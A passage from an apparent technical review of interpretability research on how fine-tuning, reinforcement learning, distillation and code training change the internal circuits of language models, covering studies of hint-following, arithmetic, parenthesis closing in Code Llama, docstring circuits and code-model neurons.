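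To find out what had changed, they ran the model from each stage with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, leaving everything else the same. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, for cues in which the user suggests an answer, the swap moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level, whichever model received the patterns. The last stage therefore seems to have changed mainly where heads in the middle layers attend.

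The researchers set success criteria in advance and list thirteen that their results did not meet. The most important required the six layers to have more than twice the effect of any control set. Tulu failed it because some random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the head with the largest effect in the circuit. The researchers then ran new controls that excluded the circuit's layers, and each of the 20 random sets per model moved less than 30% of the difference.

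The second test supports their account, but less strongly than passing the original rule would have, because they chose which layers to exclude after seeing the first results on the same questions. In a related test, they adjusted a model's attention to the cue to match that of the other stage. They had required this to move at least 60% of the difference in all four cases, but in one case it moved only 51%. The only evidence for when they set the rules is the project's own log.

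The finding is mostly limited to multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, resetting the circuit reversed 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Resetting the best random sets of heads reversed 7% and 5%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit's heads may overlap with heads that choose the letter of an answer. If so, much of the circuit could be a general mechanism for picking an option, and cues would be just one influence on it.

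### Tasks the base model could already do

All of these studies tested an ability that the base model already had. Llama-7B answered two thirds of the boxes questions before any fine-tuning, and GPT-2 small almost always picked the right name in IOI. Jain and colleagues had made sure that their models could count, and most of the base models in the cue study followed cues in plain text. When a useful circuit already exists, strengthening or redirecting it is often the quickest way for training to reduce the loss. We would therefore expect fine-tuning to preserve circuits at a high rate on tasks like these, but we can't assume the same for other tasks.

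In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the same fine-tuning data led to different solutions depending on what the model could already do. A model that had often counted "b" in pretraining could learn to count "b" properly even if most of the fine-tuning data allowed the shortcut, while one that had rarely done so tended to learn the shortcut.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) makes a similar criticism, arguing that research should focus on tasks where fine-tuning improves performance. The boxes study partly does this, because arithmetic training raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, but it does not cover tasks at which the base model fails. By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that heads that had contributed almost nothing in the base model became critical after training on mathematical reasoning.

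## When does fine-tuning produce a different algorithm?

Fine-tuning seems most likely to produce new circuits when the base model does a task badly, or when the new training makes it predict text in a different way. But a new circuit does not always implement a new algorithm. Most studies that report a change show that the fine-tuned model uses different components or connections, but do not work out the steps that either model follows.

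### Mathematics the base model does badly

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, by Xu Wang and colleagues, examines five kinds of mathematics problem that base models mostly get wrong. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B before and after a fine-tuning run that changed all its weights.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
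| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100% |

LoRA gave similar accuracy at its largest setting. The researchers extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, each time keeping the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effect on the output. They then counted the nodes (attention heads and MLP layers) and edges that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, and computed a change rate:

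$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{c_t}{S_0}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of nodes or edges that changed between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$, $S_0$ is the number in the initial circuit, and $n$ is the number of intervals. If the initial circuit has 1,000 edges, a rate of 10% means an average of 100 edges entered or left per interval.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes in the three tasks the researchers highlight. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the changes became smaller as accuracy rose. Edges also changed more than nodes in two other open models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, when the researchers fine-tuned them on addition and subtraction. OPT, the largest of the three models, changed most.

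Xu Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by changing the connections (edges) between components (nodes). Comparing edges with nodes gives only weak support for this, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. A head could exchange most of its edges and still count as the same node. We would therefore expect edges to change more than nodes in almost any comparison, including one between two imperfect searches of the same model. The researchers checked how stable their circuits were when they altered some of the examples, but they didn't subtract this variation from the change rates. They also counted an edge twice if it left and later returned.

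A practical test gives better evidence that the edge changes matter. The researchers gave extra trainable weights to the five layers where edges had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got them instead. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2% and 81.7%. The gains on the other tasks were smaller. The edge changes therefore help locate where the model benefits from more training, but they don't show what it learns there.

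The circuits found before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. Their faithfulness was already about 80% or more when the model still got most answers wrong, which is possible because a circuit can faithfully reproduce wrong answers. So comparing circuits from before and after fine-tuning may mean comparing a mechanism for bad guesses with one for addition, rather than two algorithms for addition.

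A model may use circuits from other tasks even on problems it can rarely solve. Before fine-tuning, Pythia solved only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The circuit for these problems shared 69 of its 100 strongest edges with a circuit made by merging the circuits for the two separate steps. By comparison, the circuits for the two steps shared 51 with each other.

The size of a change also depends on what researchers measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares the base version of Gemma 3 1B with four versions, each fine-tuned on a single task. The cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.96 at every layer. But when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, the similarity of the features fell steeply during training.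 Fine-tuning may have made small changes that matter a lot, or an autoencoder trained on the base model may describe the fine-tuned models less well.

### From left-to-right prediction to masked diffusion

Converting an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model is a larger change in training. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens in a text over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token.

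*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two such conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and from Llama 2 7B to DiffuLLaMA. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, Countdown and infilling. Greater-than requires completing a sentence with a later year. Countdown requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8. Infilling requires supplying a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

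For each task and pair of models, the paper uses 500 problems that both models solved and keeps the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effect in each model. It also reports the average layer of each circuit, weighted by these effects. The numbers of shared edges in the table are approximate and calculated from the paper's overlap scores.

| Task | Qwen to Dream: shared edges | Average layer | Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA: shared edges | Average layer |
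|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models largely keep their old circuits when the earlier text is enough to find the answer, as in IOI and greater-than. When the answer depends on the whole sequence, as in Countdown and infilling, the models rebuild their circuits in earlier layers.

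IOI and Countdown fit this conclusion best. Only about a third of the IOI edges survived in the Qwen pair, but removing these shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92.4%. In Countdown, hardly any edges survived. Removing selected components from the early layers lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing random or later components lowered it only to 89.4%.

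The other two tasks are less clear. In the Qwen pair, infilling kept more of its edges than IOI did, although it should belong to the rebuilt group. Infilling's move to earlier layers also depends on how many steps the diffusion model takes to fill in the text. The move was about ten layers in the main result, which used three steps, but only about three layers in a separate test with two or four steps, which is less than for greater-than. Countdown is therefore the only convincing case of a rebuilt circuit in this study.

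### New heads after training to reason

Developers often train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that this training makes new attention heads important, and compares three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked solutions. Distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above average.

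In one study, researchers extracted circuits from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and fine-tuned versions of it, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The original model's circuit had 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32, supervised fine-tuning 34, and GRPO 19. During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most of them stayed. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

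Training may not explain all of these differences. The researchers used text in the starting model's own style to find its circuit, and text in the reasoning style to find the trained models' circuits. A change in text style can change the circuit even when the weights stay the same. For example, Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written reasoning, and they found many more heads in its circuit with reasoning turned off.

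The ablations give mixed support. Removing some of the new heads from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of about one problem out of 30. On the 2025 AIME, its score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. But removing the new heads from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model raised its 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Removing a few of the heads that had appeared during supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect, reducing scores on three mathematics tests almost to zero. However, the comparison scores are those of the starting model, so the researchers seem to have removed the heads from that model. If so, the heads were already essential before fine-tuning. The researchers also used zero ablation, which can disrupt a model generally. Zero-ablating heads used for trivia questions also reduced the smaller distilled model's scores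 to zero.

*Thinking Sparks!* therefore shows that trained models use different sets of heads on these prompts. It is weaker evidence that training created new mechanisms. About two thirds of the starting model's heads remained in the circuit after distillation.

### Learning when to reason

Another possibility is that the base model can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, and training teaches it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to make base models reason without changing their weights.

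1. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they found a vector that made the base model more likely to behave that way when they added it to the model's activations.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different token, its activations determined which vector to add.

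They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models the added vectors closed. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B got 69.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, and a version trained by reinforcement learning got 97.2%. Adding the vectors raised the base model's score to 95.5%, closing 94% of the gap.

The method closed an average of 76% of the gap on three mathematics tests across four models trained by reinforcement learning, although it changed only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Adding random vectors instead made the base model worse. The paper reports an average of 11% for distilled models. That average seems to include QwQ-32B, whose developers used both distillation and reinforcement learning, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

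The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B give the fairest comparison because they started from the same base model and reached almost the same accuracy. On the school problems, the method closed 94% of the gap for the version trained by reinforcement learning and 32% for the distilled version. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

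The reinforcement learning result is good evidence that the base models could already do much of what was needed, though the trained model still determined when to do it. The conclusion about distillation is weaker because it rests on the method's failure to close more of the gap, and the researchers acknowledge that better vectors might have done so. The method worked better on the larger distilled models, perhaps because their base models could already perform more of the reasoning steps.

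A small intervention can also imitate supervised fine-tuning. In their study of misleading hints, Gupta and colleagues added a single vector to the Llama base model's activations at one layer. The model then gave the hinted answer on 87% of test prompts, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned assistant, though it answered far fewer questions correctly without a hint. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore change when a model uses an existing mechanism, at least for a behaviour as simple as following a hint.

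### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by measuring how much of a circuit each preserved. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 attention heads, to answer science questions.

To find a circuit, the researchers ran the model on pairs of chemistry questions with different answers. For each head, they learned a number between 0 and 1 that set how far to replace its output on the first question with its output on the second. They optimized these numbers to produce the second question's answer while replacing as few heads as possible, and the selected heads formed the circuit. They measured retention as the share of the original circuit's heads that were also in the trained model's circuit.

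When scores on the science questions were low, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning preserved similar amounts of the original circuit. At peak performance, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the circuit's original heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone, a difference of 15.8 percentage points.

These circuits are so large that much of the overlap could be chance. The original circuit contained 297 heads, more than half of the model's heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265 heads. A random set of that size would contain 46% of the original heads, only slightly less than the observed 52%. The reinforcement-learning circuit contained 68% of the original heads, well above the 51% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning may have replaced most of the circuit, or the search may be too unreliable to find the same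 heads twice.

Supervised fine-tuning also made the behaviour depend mostly on a small group of heads, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues call "critical specialists". Removing one of these heads badly impaired the behaviour, and keeping only that head recovered much of it. Reinforcement learning left the behaviour spread more evenly across heads, much as in the original model. In both fine-tuned models, the change in a head's role was almost unrelated to how important the head had been in the original model.

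The reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each method. Reinforcement learning may have restored heads that supervised fine-tuning had removed from the circuit, instead of preserving them throughout. The paper's retention graph shows both methods starting at 100%, which doesn't match its description of the training. The study also covers only one model and leaves out MLP layers.

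### Four possible conditions

How well the base model already performs the task is probably the best-supported condition. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing a gendered pronoun, while also training them to keep their ability to answer general questions. They measured how much a circuit changed by adding up the changes in each edge's estimated effect. Circuits changed less on tasks the model had already mastered, but they still changed considerably on the pronoun task, where accuracy started above 85%.

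This measure may overstate how much circuits are reorganised, because an edge that only becomes stronger also adds to the total. Connections involving attention heads changed more than those involving MLP layers, so studies that examine only heads may also overstate how much the whole model changed.

Other results suggest the same. GRPO recruited many more heads in Llama-3.2-1B than in the Qwen model, and *Thinking Sparks!* suggests that this is because Llama was weaker at mathematics to begin with. The earlier comparison of GPT-2 XL trained on addition from pretrained and from random weights also showed that a model's starting weights can affect which method it learns.

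There is much less evidence about how the amount of new data affects circuits. Chen and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and found no clear effect on how much circuits changed. But with more data, circuits extracted from different samples of a task became more alike, which suggests the model had learned a more consistent mechanism. These were ordinary benchmark datasets, so the results are weak evidence about training on billions of tokens.

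The size of the weight change may matter more than the number of training examples. Gupta and colleagues found that the final reinforcement-learning stage made the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 more responsive to misleading hints but had no measurable effect on the 70-billion-parameter version. That stage had changed the larger model's weights 45 times less than the smaller model's.

The distance between the old and new objectives also seems to matter, but in the masked-diffusion study it is confounded with initial ability. Conversion clearly rebuilt only the circuit for Countdown, the task on which the models had initially done worst. Accuracy on Countdown rose from 23.6% for Qwen to 47.7% for Dream, the converted model, while accuracy on IOI fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. The conversion also changed the training data. A cleaner test would compare the diffusion model with the original model after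 further training on the same data with its old objective.

All three comparisons of training methods suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more of the existing mechanisms than supervised fine-tuning does, but they are confounded by other differences. In the main experiments of *Thinking Sparks!*, the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 40 times that for GRPO. Jain and colleagues' counting experiments showed that the learning rate alone can determine whether an old mechanism survives. The comparison of the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models is the best evidence that the training method itself has an effect, but it covers only mathematical reasoning.

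### What the conditions suggest about Codex

We can apply these conditions to Codex only indirectly, because outsiders have never been able to examine its circuits. Its ability before fine-tuning varied by skill. A GPT model of the same size solved none of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, so the circuits for writing whole programs probably changed a great deal. The circuits for repeating a variable name probably changed less, since general models already have heads that copy tokens exactly.

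Codex is more likely to have kept GPT-3's circuits because both models learned to predict the next token from left to right. But Codex was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which makes change more likely if that method really does alter models more than reinforcement learning does. Its 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning also gave it far more opportunity to change than the models in these circuit studies of ordinary fine-tuning had, though none of those studies shows how much data it takes to replace a circuit.

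Codex most likely kept GPT-3's general copying circuits in some form, alongside new or heavily rewired circuits for programming. Some change was unavoidable, for example, because Codex added tokens for runs of spaces. GPT-3 had no embeddings for those tokens, so Codex had to learn them before any inherited head could use them to follow a program's indentation. OpenAI found that starting from GPT-3 did not improve Codex's final performance, which is compatible with this mixture but also with almost complete replacement of GPT-3's circuits.

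## How do models trained on code differ inside from general ones?

Llama 2 and Code Llama are the nearest available match to GPT-3 and Codex. The most direct comparison of how the two Llama models work inside covers a very small part of programming, closing the right number of parentheses. One attention head handles every case in the study in Code Llama, but only half of them in Llama 2. Most other research on the insides of code models leaves out general models, so it shows how code models work but not what training on code changed.

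Meta built Code Llama by training Llama 2 further, mostly on code, much as OpenAI had built Codex from a general model. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) draw this parallel in *Code Llama* and note that most other code models had been trained on code alone. Meta trained the three smaller Code Llama models on 500 billion additional tokens, five times as many as OpenAI used for Codex, and the largest on a trillion. Code made up 85% of the mix, and about half of the rest was text related to code. With one attempt at each HumanEval problem, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 solves 12.2% and the Code Llama model of the same size solves 33.5%. Llama 2 had already seen some code in pretraining, so this comparison is between a model trained on a little code and one trained on much more.

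### Closing parentheses

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. A comment before each line described what it should print, and the number in the line was chosen at random from 100 to 999. All the models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the researchers split the task into four sub-tasks, one for each token.

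| Model | One | Two | Three | Four | Heads accurate on two or more sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% | 2 |
| GPT-2 large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 4 |

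Rai and colleagues scored a head by multiplying its output at the last token by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct contribution to every logit. The head is right on a prompt if it contributes at least as much to the correct closing token as to each of the three wrong ones. A head counts as accurate on a sub-task if it is right on at least 70% of 350 prompts.

High accuracy on one sub-task is weak evidence that a head responds to the prompt, because a head that always favours `))` would score 100% on the two-parenthesis sub-task and 0% on the others. Heads accurate on several sub-tasks must be responding to the prompt, and these are rare. Of Code Llama's 1,024 heads, 27 are accurate on one sub-task, six on two, and only L30H0 on all four. Llama 2 has 18 heads accurate on one sub-task, two accurate on two, and none accurate on more than two.

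In Code Llama, attention head L30H0 scored almost 100% on every sub-task, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the name of the first function whose parenthesis is still open. The comparison favours the head because it only has to rank four tokens, while the full model has to pick the right one from its whole vocabulary. The score also covers only what the head writes to the output. Earlier layers must supply information about how many parentheses are open, so L30H0 is the last step of a circuit that remains mostly unknown.

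### Llama 2's version of the head

L30H0 in Llama 2 is accurate on the two- and three-parenthesis sub-tasks, according to the study's appendix. Code Llama started from Llama 2's weights, so further training seems to have broadened what an existing head does instead of creating a new one.

The appendix suggests that this holds for other heads too. At least 12 of the 20 heads that are accurate in Llama 2 are also accurate in Code Llama, whereas two random sets of the same sizes would share fewer than one head on average. Five of the 12 are accurate on the same sub-task in both models, four are accurate on more sub-tasks in Code Llama, and three on a different one. Some of them may just favour one token on every prompt, but even that behaviour would have persisted through 500 billion tokens of further training. Two MLP neurons also serve the same pair of sub-tasks in both models.

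Rai and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit for each sub-task, keeping all the MLP layers and adding heads until faithfulness reached 90%. They counted a head once for each token position where it works. For one parenthesis, Code Llama's circuit had 31 heads and Llama 2's had nine. The numbers were almost equal for two parentheses, but for three, Code Llama's circuit had five heads and Llama 2's had 50. Training on code evidently didn't make the circuits simpler for every sub-task.

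### How sound components lose out

Rai and colleagues attribute the models' errors to interference. Many heads and neurons influence which token a model chooses, but most are unreliable, and the model makes a mistake when these outweigh the few that reliably favor the right answer.

In a test of how selective the components are, a component counted as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half of its highest logit. Some components promoted the right token on most of the prompts that needed it, but hardly any promoted it only on those prompts. One Code Llama neuron, for example, raises `)` when its activation is negative and both `)))` and `))))` when its activation is positive. The activation is negative when the line needs one parenthesis and positive when it needs four, so the neuron helps in both cases. But whenever it raises `))))` it also raises `)))`, so other components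 have to determine which of the two the model predicts.

If this account is right, strengthening the reliable heads should fix the errors without training. The researchers ranked the heads, first by how many sub-tasks each was accurate on, and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a constant between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised Llama 2's accuracy on four parentheses from 1% to about 100%, and Code Llama needed five. They strengthened the same heads on every sub-task, and accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed nearly perfect, so the method didn't simply push the models towards longer tokens.

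Llama 2 therefore already had most of what it needed for a sub-task that it almost always failed. Fine-tuning is more likely to build something new when the base model performs poorly, but here it could have improved performance a lot just by strengthening existing attention heads. Arithmetic training apparently did something similar for the boxes task in Llama-7B.

The evidence for interference is good on these prompts, but all of them follow one template. Rai and colleagues warn that synthetic data may exaggerate how well their method works and may miss components that suppress noise. On HumanEval, strengthening 20 heads chosen for the parentheses task helped Llama 2 solve nine more of the 164 problems, while Code Llama solved one fewer.

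### What else Meta changed

The difference between the two versions of L30H0 must come from Code Llama's further training. Because that training included more than code, the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that training on code specialised the head.

Meta also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to fill gaps in text by cutting most training documents into three parts at random points and moving the middle part to the end. The model thus learned to write the middle after seeing the text on both sides. This could affect how a model tracks open parentheses, because the text after a gap may contain parentheses that close earlier ones.

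A later training stage changed how the model represents position. Llama 2 and Code Llama rotate pairs of dimensions in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so a match between them depends on how far apart they are. For pair $i$ of a vector with $d$ dimensions, the angle per token is

$$\theta_i = \theta^{-2i/d}$$

Meta raised the base $\theta$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 so that Code Llama could handle longer files. For a pair of dimensions halfway through the vector, where the exponent is −1/2, the rotation slows from 0.01 to 0.001 radians per token. Any head that relied on the distance between tokens, such as a previous-token head, may have had to change. A difference in such a head between Llama 2 and Code Llama could therefore be due to the new base alone.

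Code Llama has also had more training than Llama 2. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, object to comparing the two because the effect of code can't be separated from the effect of extra data. A fair control would be Llama 2 after another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. Meta also kept Llama 2's original learning rate during the code training because this gave the best results. A rate that high can destroy old mechanisms, as it did in Jain and colleagues' counting experiments.

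Pythia, a general model whose training data include code from GitHub, gets 83% of the four-parenthesis prompts right, although none of its heads is accurate on more than two sub-tasks. A model can therefore get most of these prompts right without an all-purpose head like L30H0 and without being specialised in code.

Rai and colleagues did not swap components between Llama 2 and Code Llama. Putting Code Llama's L30H0 weights into Llama 2 would help show whether the head itself has changed or whether it now receives better information from earlier layers.

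### A circuit for docstrings

Researchers know much more about how a far smaller model predicts argument names in Python docstrings. The model has four attention layers and no MLP layers, and it was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python. A docstring is the text inside a function that explains what the function does. Suppose a function takes the arguments `load, size, files, last`, and its docstring has so far described `load` and `size`, each on a line beginning with `:param`. After the next `:param`, the model should predict `files`.

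The two researchers who found the circuit traced it by activation patching. Numbering layers and heads from zero, it works as follows.

1. At the comma after `size` in the function's definition, L1H4 attends back to `size` and copies it.
2. At `files` in the definition, L2H0 attends to that comma and picks up `size`. The position of `files` now records which argument came before it.
3. At the last `param`, L1H4 acts as an induction head. It attends to the `size` that followed the previous `param` in the docstring, and copies it to the current position.
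4. L3H0 and L3H6 use `size` to find the position in the definition that records `size` as its predecessor. They attend to `files` there and copy it to the output.

The last step is close to ordinary induction, but the search starts from a name copied from elsewhere in the docstring. The model also has to pass the predecessor along in two steps because a comma separates the arguments.

Attention head L1H4 behaves in two ways, depending partly on the current token. At a comma it attends a few tokens back, and at `param` it performs induction. A score based on only one of these behaviours would miss the other, which could easily happen in a comparison between Llama 2 and Code Llama.

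The model seems to solve the task in more than one way. It also predicts the third argument on the third line to some extent, without matching names. To isolate the matching circuit, the researchers added arguments to the definition so that counting lines or ruling out names already used would fail. The model's accuracy then fell from about 75% to 56% (chance is 17%). Eight heads alone reached 42%, and adding three more raised this to 58%. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads hurt performance, as in the parentheses study.

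Later studies re-examined the circuit in the same four-layer model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that an automatic search found most of the original heads, but found one of them, L1H2, only in a circuit of 258 edges, compared with 37 in the original. The search in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) left out three of the eight heads, including L2H0, yet its circuit performed slightly better than the original on prompts the model gets right. Even in a model this small, the list of heads depends on the search method. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to several published circuits and used the same four-layer model for the docstring task.

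No one appears to have published a test of the docstring circuit in a larger model. Code Llama would be a natural place to look, since Meta mentions writing docstrings as a use for the model's ability to fill in gaps. But a larger model might do the docstring task differently. Three-layer models could do it only if they had MLP layers, so these layers may provide another way to do the task.

### Do two code models agree with each other?

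If training on code led to one particular internal arrangement, separately trained code models should share it. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (July 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports.

For each construct, Wilam wrote many prompts that used it in different ways and kept the MLP neurons that were active in all of them. Other prompts contained the same keyword without its grammatical role, for example "for" inside a comment. Removing the neurons that were also active on those prompts leaves the ones dedicated to the construct:

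$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of neurons active for the construct, and $B$ is the set active when the keyword appears alone. If a construct activates 200 neurons and 150 of them also respond to the keyword alone, the fraction is 50/200, or 0.25.

Ranking code constructs by how many dedicated neurons they have gives a similar order in Qwen and DeepSeek. The rank correlation is 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 would mean an identical order. The fraction of dedicated neurons peaks around layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen, but around layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Within each model, the layers are roughly the same for both programming languages. Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get dedicated neurons, while the model determines which layers those neurons are in.

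In both models, the average fraction is also two to three times as large for Rust as for Python, which Wilam attributes to Rust's stricter syntax. Both models share neurons between the two languages, but DeepSeek shares almost twice as many as Qwen. DeepSeek's neurons dedicated to loops overlap by 53% between Python and Rust, compared with 34% in Qwen.

The agreement is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it looks, because both models received the same prompts, and a keyword whose ordinary and bare uses look very different would tend to score high in any model. The disagreement over layers is also weaker evidence of a real difference, because Wilam used the same activity cutoff for both models, and activations can differ in scale between models and between layers. With that cutoff, nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers counts as active.

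Only one of the four combinations of model and language, Qwen on Python, has had a causal test. Wilam ablated the dedicated neurons for seven constructs. For imports, "try", "while" and "assert", this clearly harmed prediction of the construct more than prediction of the bare keyword, and more than ablating random neurons did. Two other results were marginal, and "break" failed the test. The effects were small. For imports, the extra loss was 0.054 in log probability, or about a 5% drop in the probability of the right token.

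The comparison includes no general models, so the differences between Qwen and DeepSeek don't measure the effect of training on code. They do show how much two code models can differ for other reasons, including their data, design and random starting weights.

### Looking for the source of Python

Code models often write Python when a prompt doesn't specify a language. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (October 2026), Kumar, Maity and colleagues searched for components that produce this preference in five open base code models, including Code Llama 7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each. They compared Python with Rust, C# and PHP, which gives 15 combinations of base model and language.

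Their main prompts show a short function in one language and end with a comment naming that language, so the next token has to begin a new function. Each model's score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the total probability of tokens typical of the other language minus the total probability of tokens typical of Python. For Rust, they searched for a circuit as follows.

1. They mean-ablated each attention head and MLP layer on the Rust prompt, and kept the 12 components whose removal lowered the score most.
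2. They copied those components' outputs from the Rust run into the Python run, and looked for a smaller set that produced at least 90% of the resulting shift.
3. They compared this set with 30 random sets of the same size. It counted as a localised circuit if it moved the model towards Rust and differed significantly from the random sets.

Kumar and colleagues found a localised circuit in one of the 15 combinations when they kept 12 components, and in six when they repeated the search and kept 40. The models and prompts were the same, so a researcher could have reported the preference as localised or not depending on how many components they kept, a choice that papers often don't justify.

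Even the six successful circuits mostly had weak effects. Four shifted the score by less than 0.07, while the scores for the two prompts differed by about 1.5 to 1.8. One of these four, Code Llama's circuit for Rust, was a single MLP layer and the only circuit found with both settings. The other two circuits shifted the score by 0.61 (C# in the smallest DeepSeek model) and 1.25 (PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B). Only the PHP circuit made the other language's syntax more likely than Python's on a Python prompt. The circuits sat at different depths in different models and had no structure in common, though most relied on MLP layers instead of attention heads.

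This may also have little to do with a preference for Python. The prompts name a language, so the score largely measures whether a model follows the label. On ten plain requests without a label, 12 of the 15 combinations still leaned towards Python, but much less strongly. Code Llama's average score in the comparison with Rust was −0.01. On naturally written programs, the difference between paired prompts fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01, because those prompts rarely stop where a new function begins.

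Instruction tuning increased the difference between the labelled prompts in all 15 combinations, by 12% on average. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a stronger language preference, but it could equally mean that the tuned models follow labels more closely.

### Does code improve other abilities?

Training on code may also affect how a model handles ordinary language. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Code Llama on a harder version of the boxes task, in which objects move between boxes after the initial description. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter Code Llama models clearly beat the Llama 2 models they came from. At 7 billion parameters, the gain was small, and neither model beat informed guessing for boxes whose contents had changed.

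Kim and colleagues also retested FLoat, the version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic in the earlier boxes study. On boxes whose contents had changed, FLoat got 5.9% right and Llama-7B got 4.3%, both below the guessing baseline. The arithmetic training had made the model better at looking up an object in a fixed description, but not much better at following changes. Because Kim and colleagues measured only performance, it remains unclear whether the larger Code Llama models track changes with strengthened circuits or new ones.

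In a controlled experiment, Petty and colleagues trained 374-million-parameter models from scratch on different shares of code. In one series, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the ordinary text with code. In another, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added as much as 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five models from different seeds for each mixture.

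Training on more code helped the models translate English sentences into logical formulas. On the hardest examples in one test, the trend predicts a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. Arithmetic also improved, although in the first series it was best with 40% to 50% code. But more code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, general knowledge, and working out what a speaker implies. These losses also appeared when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same, so seeing less English can't be the only cause.

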